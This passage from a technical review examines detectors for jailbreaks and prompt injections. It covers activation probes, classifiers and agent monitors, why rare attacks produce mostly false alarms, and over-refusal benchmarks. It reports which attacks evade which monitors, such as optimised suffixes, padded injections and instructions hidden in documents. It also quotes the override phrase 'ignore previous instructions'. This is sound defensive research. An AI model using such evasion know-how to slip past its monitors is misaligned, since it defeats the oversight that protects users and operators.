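| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| **Mean of all twelve** | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

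On Llama 3, MTK ranked SAA prompts above most benign prompts and still missed 99.8% of them. To see how this can happen, let $F(a)$ be the share of benign prompts that score higher than attack $a$. If no scores are tied, the AUROC for a set of attacks $A$ is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} F(a)$$

The AUROC therefore depends only on the average of $F(a)$, while the TPR depends on how many attacks have an $F(a)$ below the realised FPR. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts score higher than an attack. If 90% of the attacks scored above every benign prompt and each of the other 10% scored below 58% of benign prompts, a threshold with an FPR of 5.4% would catch 90% of the attacks. The AUROC would also be 0.942 if every attack scored below exactly 5.8% of benign prompts, but the same threshold would then catch none.

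SAA on Llama-2 is close to the case in which every attack is missed, so a small rise in FPR, from 5.4% to 7.6% (27 to 38 false alarms among 500 benign prompts), was enough to catch every SAA prompt. If attack and benign scores had been normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.942 would have given a TPR of about 73% at the original threshold.

A threshold that happened to be slightly lower could therefore have made MTK look excellent on this family. Chance matters less on Llama 3, where 8.2% of benign prompts score higher than the average SAA prompt and the threshold flagged only 3.2% of benign prompts.

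The optimised suffix seems to hide these attacks on the two Llama models. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed the suffix from their set of 850 different requests, MTK's TPR rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama 2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama 3. On both models, and on Vicuna, the complete SAA prompts had fewer malicious anchors near them than benign prompts. MTK could still rank them as unusual because its isolation forest responds to any departure from the normal pattern of ranks, including one that looks more benign than usual.

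Other detectors missed different families. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20% despite an AUROC of at least 0.85. In other cases, the detector failed to rank attacks above benign prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.090, so no threshold could have caught most of those attacks without flagging nearly all benign prompts.

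At a target FPR of 1%, the highest average TPR of any internal detector was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama 3. MTK averaged between 12.5% and 36.9%. At a 5% target, MTK caught more attacks than the linear probe on three of the four models, but at 1% the probe caught more on three of the four. The perplexity filter averaged at most 17.1% at the 1% target, yet it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. It could therefore cover a specific gap in an internal detector with little downside.

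These figures come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, and much larger current models may behave differently. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular product. Some of the tests used adapted versions of GradSafe and HiddenDetect, so the results can't be used to rank the detectors. Some attack families were small, including one with only 19 prompts. The tests used published attacks that nobody had adjusted to evade these detectors, and attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate further.

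### Changing the reference set

A developer who learns that a detector misses SAA might add examples of SAA to its reference set. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious anchors with prompts built like SAA attacks, which they kept separate from the test attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 anchors with ordinary harmful requests from the same collection as the originals. After each change, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. The table gives TPRs averaged over three reference sets.

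| Model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA anchors | Other families, control | Other families, with SAA anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-2, detection was no worse with the change than in the control. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, MTK caught every SAA prompt, but its detection rate on the other eleven families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, detection of SAA didn't improve, and detection of the other families fell by more than three quarters. A developer who had tested Llama 3 or Vicuna only on SAA, the family being fixed, would have seen perfect detection and missed the losses on the other families.

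One probable reason for the losses is that new malicious anchors are also close to some benign prompts and raise those prompts' ranks. The benign trajectories then vary more, so other attacks stand out less.

The anchors affect detection even when nobody chooses them with a particular attack in mind. MTK draws its anchors at random from larger pools. When the researchers redrew only the anchors, keeping the test prompts and the forest's random seed fixed, the TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3% over 50 seeds. The 100% in the table of attack families comes from the random seed that MTK's developers configured for Mistral.

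The configured seeds ranked first of 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers used those seeds, but they recommend reporting results over many draws. However, the variation between draws was not always larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

Small flaws in the reference data can also have a measurable effect. Three of the malicious anchors for Llama-2 had formatting errors and often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of these entries in the reference set (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful requests lowered the AUROC, so part of MTK's apparent ability to recognise SAA came from data errors.

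### Very long inputs

Traffic can also differ from the calibration set in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The test concerns harmful content more than manipulative form, but the length problem applies to any detector that combines scores from many tokens. The researchers trained the probes and set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, made by combining a short request with whole repositories of code.

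As with perplexity, averaging over tokens hides a short attack in a long prompt. If 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score 0, the average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only about 0.0002 in one of 900,000. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but it gives a long benign prompt many more chances to raise a false alarm, just as an answer has more chances when the threshold is checked at every token.

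| Probe | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest tokens in both training and use, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest rolling average | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but still averages over the whole prompt. The rolling-average probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage can still produce a high score. It handled long prompts almost as well as probes trained on them directly. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors'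 memory.

The rolling-average design did not fix the errors caused by the other changes in traffic. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

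They also tested how much the threshold depended on the weight given to each kind of error. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. When the weight for missed attacks was 1, the rolling-average probe flagged 0.4% of long benign prompts instead of 1.2%, but missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%. The validation and test data came from different kinds of traffic, so these figures also include some error from applying the threshold to new kinds of input.

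### New datasets and new places to hide attacks

Research papers often draw training and test examples from the same collections, which hides these problems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) instead trains linear probes on 17 of 18 datasets and tests them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On four language models, the usual method of mixing the datasets gave an AUROC 0.080 to 0.165 higher than this test did.

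The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets, as PIShield probably did with exam questions. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the probes' most important features were shortcuts of this kind.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested thresholds set on typed prompts by applying them to documents. The test covered three text classifiers and a language model acting as a judge, none of which reads the protected model's activations. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one collection. At the same thresholds, the classifier ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of benign e-mails and tables, and the two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 14.5% and 2.7%.

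Across all the attack sets, the classifiers' miss rates ranged from 1% for one set of jailbreaks to 97% for harmless-looking instructions hidden in documents, such as an order to answer in code. Unlike the classifiers, the judge raised fewer false alarms than it was set for, flagging 0.1% of benign documents instead of 1%, but it missed 80.5% of those hidden instructions. Its AUROC for them was 0.909, so it could separate most attacks from benign documents. But its scores for documents were lower overall, which made the threshold too high. A developer who monitored only false alarms would have thought the judge had improved.

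Biswas also reports that the detectors assigned a very high probability of being benign to the attacks they missed. For the three classifiers, this follows almost entirely from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. Any attack that scored below them had an estimated probability of being benign above 97%. Even so, a developer who sent only inputs with scores near 0.5 for review would not see any of these attacks.

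### Retraining and recalibration

Attacks also change over time. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model as a text classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then trained the detector on its own labels. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on all the labels collected so far. At an FPR of 0.1%, this raised the TPR over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, matching the TPR from retraining with correct labels for every prompt. Universal jailbreaks (templates that work with many different requests) changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label most of the next week's attacks correctly.

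The method needs a good initial detector and frequent updates. With only one week of correctly labelled data and an FPR of 0.3%, weekly self-training gave a TPR of 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. Retraining every two months gave 95.5%, no better than never retraining. Using only the half of the data the detector was least certain about was slightly worse than not retraining.

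Piet and colleagues also report a result that is discouraging for detectors that read activations. They trained a classifier on top of a frozen language model, a setup that resembles a probe more closely than their main detector does. At an FPR of 1%, self-training reduced the classifier's TPR from 96.4% to 95.6%, while retraining on correct labels raised it to 99.9%. Self-training evidently failed because the classifier's own labels were not accurate enough, since the frozen model's signals were sufficient when the labels were correct.

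The dataset may also make self-training look easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are combinations of 76 templates with different harmful requests, sampled according to the templates' popularity on a website. Later months therefore repeat many templates from earlier months. The self-trained detector caught 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of prompts with optimised suffixes, two kinds of attack that are not in the dataset. The comparisons also fix each detector's FPR, so they do not test whether a deployed threshold would have kept the FPR at its target.

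Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor to find unfamiliar attacks. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor extracts the template from the prompt, combines it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of those with optimised suffixes, at an FPR of 1% on ordinary prompts. The monitor acts only after a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new training examples than to blocking attacks.

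Qian and colleagues' monitor for new attack sources raises an alarm only when no single known source explains the activations of recent prompts, so switching from one known attack to another should not cause a lasting alarm. The version that uses only recent prompts detected 45.8% of new sources, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Adding either version to MTK or Prompt-Guard-2 increased the interception rate for originally successful jailbreaks by 7 to 10 percentage points.

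However, the method assumes that the stream consists of attacks. Ordinary benign prompts would also look unlike every known attack, so a developer would first have to pick out the suspicious streams.

Recalibrating on recent traffic corrects a threshold when users' habits change, but undetected attacks in that traffic can push the new threshold too high. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 logged prompts exceed it, and 5 of those 10 are attacks. The benign FPR is then about 0.5% instead of the intended 1%, and the detector misses more attacks than it would at the intended rate. Only the highest-scoring prompts affect where the threshold falls, so a person can correct most of the error by checking the top few dozen and removing the attacks.

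## Why rare manipulation produces mostly false alarms

Recalibration can bring a detector's false-positive rate back to its target, but nearly all of its alarms may still be false. Benign requests usually far outnumber attacks, so a detector that flags 1% of benign requests and 90% of attacks can raise many more false alarms than true ones.

### From error rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the base rate. Attacks that the detector flags make up a share $\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ of all inputs, and benign inputs that it flags make up a share $(1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

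$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is manipulative, so there are 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 benign requests. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 900 of the attacks and flags 99,990 of the benign requests. Its precision is 900/100,890, or 0.9%. If each alarm took one minute to review, the service would need about 210 reviewers working eight hours a day.

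The hypothetical detector that caught 90 of 100 attacks and flagged 9 of 900 benign inputs had the same TPR and FPR, but its precision was 91% because 10% of the inputs in that test were attacks.

The formula is easier to reason about in terms of odds. Dividing the share of flagged attacks by the share of flagged benign inputs gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{precision}}{1-\mathrm{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

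The first factor on the right depends only on the traffic, and the second only on the detector and its threshold. In the example, the odds that a request is an attack are 1 to 9,999 before the detector runs. An alarm multiplies those odds by 90 (a TPR of 90% divided by an FPR of 1%), which raises them to about 1 to 111. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the ratio of TPR to FPR would have to be 9,999. With a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in roughly 11,000 benign requests.

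Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. A perfect TPR would multiply the odds by 100 instead of 90, raising precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Halving the FPR would raise it to 1.8%. A stricter threshold that cut the FPR to 0.1% and the TPR to 45% would raise precision to 4.3%, but the detector would miss 550 attacks a day instead of 100.

The table shows precision for a detector with a TPR of 90%.

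| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

When attacks are rare, making them ten times rarer has almost the same effect on precision as making the FPR ten times higher.

An FPR of 0.009% is hard to reach. If attack and benign scores were normally distributed with equal variances, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.9998 to catch 90% of attacks at that rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about a third. A developer would also need to test about 33,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to confirm the rate with 95% confidence. The assumed TPR is generous, since none of the internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested averaged a TPR above 41.6% at a target FPR of 1%.

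Shire and Kim (2026) did the same calculation in *PIDS-Bench* for a text classifier they had trained to detect prompt injections. Its F1 score on held-out data was above 0.98. With nine benign inputs per attack, its precision was 89.3%, which implies that its TPR was about 75 times its FPR. With 999 benign inputs per attack, the same ratio gives a precision of 7.0%. Shire and Kim call the second mix realistic, but they don't measure the share of attacks in real traffic.

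A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the worked example, the flagged requests are 1% of the traffic but contain 90% of the attacks. One in 112 flagged requests is an attack, compared with one in 99,000 of the rest. A flag is therefore a good reason to run a second, more resource-intensive check, but a poor reason to refuse a request outright.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

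Computer security researchers encountered this problem well before language models existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with the example of a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People find this surprising because they tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

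Axelsson then imagines a computer installation with a few dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 audit records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about 10 records. If the detector examines the records in groups of ten, it classifies 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions. With a perfect TPR and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of the alarms are true. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces this only to 58%. With a perfect TPR and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of the alarms are true.

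Axelsson was concerned with how people respond to false alarms. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. A security officer who receives a hundred alarms a day, 98 of them false, would probably stop investigating them, even with enough time to do so.

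He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Developers should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect the detector to find. The detector in the worked example has an FPR of only 1%, but it raises 111 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Axelsson also compared his target with published test results. The best detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to it. The two anomaly detectors in his comparison, which flagged unusual behaviour, had FPRs at least ten times too high. This is a small sample of old systems, but any detector built from normal behaviour alone has the same problem, because unusual benign inputs can be far more common than attacks.

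Axelsson acknowledged that the argument depends on assumed numbers. He called his base rate subjective and wrote that proving detectors couldn't meet the standard would take as much further work as proving they could. His prediction that the problem wouldn't get easier has held up in at least one respect. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial system Cisco built to protect language models. They write that the need for very low false-positive rates and the rarity of attacks both limit detection accuracy.

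### Many checks in one session

An AI agent may read dozens of web pages, e-mails and files in a single session, and a detector may check each of them. If each check has a probability $f$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $m$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

With an FPR of $f$ = 0.1% per check and 100 checks per session, 9.5% of benign sessions would trigger an alarm. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of benign sessions, the developer would need an FPR of about 0.001% per check.

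If 1 session in 10,000 contained an attack and the detector caught every one, a session-level false positive rate of 9.5% would give a precision of 0.1%.

If false alarms always occurred together, only 0.1% of benign sessions would have any. Real systems should fall between these extremes. To find out where, a developer has to measure the false alarm rate for whole sessions, as with checks on every token of an answer.

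*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) made such a measurement for prompt-injection detectors. AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, includes tasks such as paying a bill or organising a trip, along with the correct sequence of tool calls for each. Liu ran those calls in an environment with no attacks and collected 339 outputs from 97 tasks, so all of them were benign. The detectors were text classifiers at their default thresholds. Liu counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs, because a deployment would either drop the output or stop the task.

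The last column of the table shows the share of tasks that would be blocked if false alarms were independent and every task had the average number of outputs, about 3.5.

| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Benign tasks blocked | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 70.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71.4% |

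The independence formula is a good approximation for most of these detectors, though the first row is based on only two flagged outputs. It overestimates the share of tasks blocked by PIGuard, whose false alarms were more concentrated in certain tasks. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer-service work, ProtectAI v1 flagged 5.1% of benign outputs but blocked only 6.8% of tasks, compared with the formula's estimate of about 11%.

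PIGuard flagged only 0.3% of benign inputs in the BELLS-O tests, but in Liu's test it gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Its developers hadn't trained it on tool outputs, and short machine-written messages evidently differ from its training text.

A detector can, however, have a low false-positive rate on this kind of text. The Horizon-Labs detector, which its developers trained on inputs like those an agent sees, flagged none of the 339 outputs and 0.7% of those on the second benchmark. With its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections. But even with no false alarms in 339 outputs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.9%, and at that rate it would still block many long sessions.

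### A study of detectors for hijacked agents

Tests often contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agents. Abnormal examples made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that included both normal and abnormal ones. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six reported no test on a second benchmark. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

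Injection detectors that check individual inputs have been tested similarly. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), attacks made up 88.2% of the combined test set. The paper warns that this share inflates the area under its curve of precision against TPR. Random scores would give an area of about 0.88 on such a test set, but about 0.02 if 2% of the inputs were attacks. At an FPR of 1%, the detectors in the paper caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks.

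Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors, mostly on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. These detectors use the record of an agent's tool calls after a session has ended, rather than activations. The record shows which tools the agent used, with what arguments, and sometimes what the tools returned. The precision formula still applies, because it depends only on the TPR, FPR and base rate, but the error rates don't carry over to activation-based detectors.

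The simplest detector of interest is a logistic regression that uses how often the agent called each tool, plus ten features of its behaviour, such as session length. The researchers set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of attacked training sessions, so that it would catch about 80% of attacks, whatever the resulting false positive rate. They used the same rule for a recurrent network, which processes the tool calls in order, and for a classifier based on word frequencies in the full text.

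They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The table gives AlignmentCheck's results under its own decision rule with two language models.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
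| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | at least 77.1% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

When 2% of sessions are attacks, the logistic regression has a precision of 7.6%, which means it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In the test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, the same error rates give a precision of about 80%. If 1 session in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be 0.4%.

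The threshold rule partly explains this. When the researchers averaged precision over all thresholds, weighting each by the additional attacks it caught, the logistic regression reached 23.2% at a 2% attack rate. A stricter threshold would therefore raise precision but miss more attacks.

#### The kind of benign sessions matters

Precision also depends on the mix of benign sessions in the test, because the overall FPR averages the rates for each kind of benign session, weighted by how common that kind is. AgentDrift includes ordinary benign sessions and "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives.

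At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision would be 0.117 if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The reported 0.076 is for a mix with 27% hard negatives. Replacing ordinary sessions with hard negatives would therefore cut precision by a factor of three, a larger change than doubling the attack rate, which would roughly double it. A reported precision is hard to interpret without both the attack rate and a description of the benign examples.

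#### Unfamiliar tools

Giving agents new tools changes the detector's inputs. To imitate this, the researchers hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test sessions and changed nothing else. When they hid every name, the logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.787 and its FPR rose from 0.192 to 0.657. At that FPR and a 2% attack rate, its precision would be at most 3.0%, even if it caught every attack.

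The recurrent network did worse, with its FPR rising from 0.045 to 0.737. It represents every unknown tool with the same vector, but the training data contained no unknown tools, so training never gave that vector a useful value. The logistic regression had a related problem. If a session contains no familiar tool, all its tool counts are zero. When the researchers held out a whole domain, such as e-mail or banking, with all its tools, these zeros shifted every session's score towards "attack" by the same amount.

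The researchers fixed this failure fairly simply, by retraining the recurrent network with each tool name replaced by the unknown one 20% of the time. Its FPR then stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 as they hid more tool names. But unfamiliar domains can make a threshold unreliable even when there are no untrained inputs. Another detector, which turns each step into a vector with a general-purpose text encoder, had an FPR of 0.001 on familiar domains and up to 0.106 on unfamiliar ones. In two other unfamiliar domains, it missed many more attacks.

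#### A second benchmark

The researchers then tested the AgentDrift detectors on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so most could learn to recognise attacks there.

The word-frequency classifier was almost perfect on AgentDrift because each kind of session came from its own template. For example, the token "2026" occurred in 74.2% of benign training sessions but only 4.6% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of the successfully attacked sessions and in no benign one. A classifier can learn these differences without learning how a hijacked agent behaves, so the one detector in the table with high precision probably wouldn't keep it on other data.

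AlignmentCheck, which the researchers hadn't trained on either benchmark, ranked AgentDojo sessions well using Llama 3.3, with an AUROC of 0.930. But it flagged 17.3% of benign sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of benign sessions, and its precision at the same attack rate would be 32.0%, with a 95% interval from 20.3% to 59.1%. The same version had the highest false positive rate in the table on AgentDrift, so a developer couldn't have predicted its false positive rate on one benchmark from its rate on the other.

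The study has several limits. AgentDrift is synthetic, there were only 392 benign AgentDojo sessions, and most of the detectors were simple designs built for the study. The attackers also didn't adapt to the detectors, although one small test suggests that adapting could be easy. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the text an attacker controls, the logistic regression's TPR fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still have worked. When nearly all alarms are false, a lower TPR reduces precision in proportion.

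### Estimating the base rate

All these calculations assume a base rate, and developers seldom know theirs. The obvious way to estimate it is to count alarms and correct for the detector's errors. If $q$ is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, then

$$q = \pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

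The service with 10 million requests a day flags 1.0089% of them. With the correct FPR of 1.00%, the formula gives the true base rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developer believes the FPR is 0.99%, it gives 2.1 in 10,000, more than double. If the developer believes it is 1.01%, the estimate is negative.

The estimate is so sensitive because nearly all the alarms are false. The developer is subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either can be larger than the difference between them. If 10% of the requests were attacks, the same mistake about the FPR would change the estimate only from 10.00% to 10.01%.

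To measure a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3.8 million requests known to be benign. Those requests would also have to resemble current traffic, on which the actual false positive rate can differ from its target by whole percentage points.

People can label requests instead, but a random sample is inefficient. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random requests contain no attacks. The developer could then conclude only that the base rate is probably below 0.3%, which is thirty times its true value. Labelling 1,000 flagged requests works better. About 9 of them should be attacks, and the developer could use that count to estimate that the detector catches between roughly 400 and 1,700 attacks a day.

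This count still leaves out the attacks the detector misses. To include them, the developer must divide the count by the true positive rate (TPR), which comes from tests on known attacks. If the real TPR is 45% when the developer thinks it is 90%, the estimate will be half the true number. Attacks of a kind the detector never flags don't affect the count.

Direct measurement takes a lot of work. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They found matches on 20,350 pages. After checking the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups, they confirmed injections on 9,676. Many of the other pages were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

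The search wrongly matched only about 0.0009% of all pages, a rate few detectors could achieve, but more than half of its matches were still false alarms.

The result also depends on whether one counts pages or sites, and on which instructions one considers manipulation. The confirmed injections were on about 1 in 124,000 pages, but they came from only 285 sites, and one site can repeat the same instruction on thousands of pages. Site operators had written about 81% of the injections themselves, some of them to protect their content from AI systems or to identify automated visitors. The search would also have missed any injection that was worded differently, so the true number is probably higher.

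Neither figure is the base rate for an AI agent, because agents don't visit pages at random. An agent that reads product reviews or job applications may meet injections much more often than one that reads a company's own files. Attack rates can also change from day to day. If someone sent the hypothetical service 10,000 extra attacks in a day, precision would rise from 0.9% to 9.0%, but the number of alarms would rise by only 9%. An increase in the FPR from 1.00% to 1.09% would add the same number of alarms, so the count alone couldn't distinguish the two.

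*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting fake voices and similar deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the hypothetical service, precision falls from 8.3% to 0.09% as the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The number of alarms is much easier to predict, because it only falls from about 109,000 to 100,000 a day over the same range.

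## Hard legitimate requests and the cost of refusing them

The calculations so far mostly use one false-positive rate for all benign requests. But a detector might almost never flag people who ask for recipes and still regularly flag virologists, security testers and jailbreak researchers, many of whose prompts are hard legitimate requests.

### Why false alarms fall on the same users

A detector whose threshold is set at a quantile of benign scores raises false alarms on the benign requests that score highest. Specialists' requests tend to score high, partly because they are rare. If a field accounts for 1 request in 1,000, a calibration set of 200 random prompts has an 82% chance of containing none from that field. Technical terms also make the text less probable and can move its activations away from those of everyday prompts. If the detector was also trained on harmful examples, a question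 about how a virus enters cells may lie closer to those examples than to the benign ones.

Suppose the scores of ordinary benign requests follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. If specialists' scores average two standard deviations higher, with the same spread, the threshold flags 37% of their requests. When specialists send 1% of the benign traffic, the overall false positive rate is only 1.4%. At 20 requests a day, a specialist gets about seven false alarms a day, while an ordinary user gets one every five days.

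The conformal rule doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee is also an average over all benign inputs. The developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each field, but that may let many attacks through. If attack scores average three standard deviations above ordinary ones, the shared threshold catches 75% of attacks. A threshold that flags only 1% of specialists' benign requests would catch 9% of them. Attackers could pose as specialists to get the higher threshold.

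A small average is therefore weak evidence about any one group. Mariaccia and colleagues cite a finding that the constitutional classifiers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38%. An increase of 0.38 percentage points could be spread evenly over all users, or it could consist of 38 extra refusals per 100 requests from a group that sends 1% of the traffic.

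### Over-refusal benchmarks

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Others ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The collection also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, so a model can't do well by answering everything. All the prompts were written by hand, which keeps the labels reliable but the collection small. One extra refusal changes the refusal rate for a type by four percentage points.

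OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts in ten categories such as privacy, violence and deception. Its developers had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones on similar topics. A panel of models then removed any that still seemed unsafe. The hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts, chosen partly because leading models tended to refuse them, so a high refusal rate on it does not show that a model refuses ordinary requests as often.

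*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* used OR-Bench to test several detectors whose thresholds flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts. The researchers then added OR-Bench prompts, labelled as benign, to each detector's training data and retested it. Most of the detectors use internal signals. For example, HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer's activations, and SaP learns the boundaries of a safe region in activation space. SelfDefend instead uses a language model to read the prompt.

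| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged after retraining | Jailbreaks caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 8% | 71%, 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 4% | 83%, 80% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 27% | 38%, 23% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 1% | 73%, 41% |
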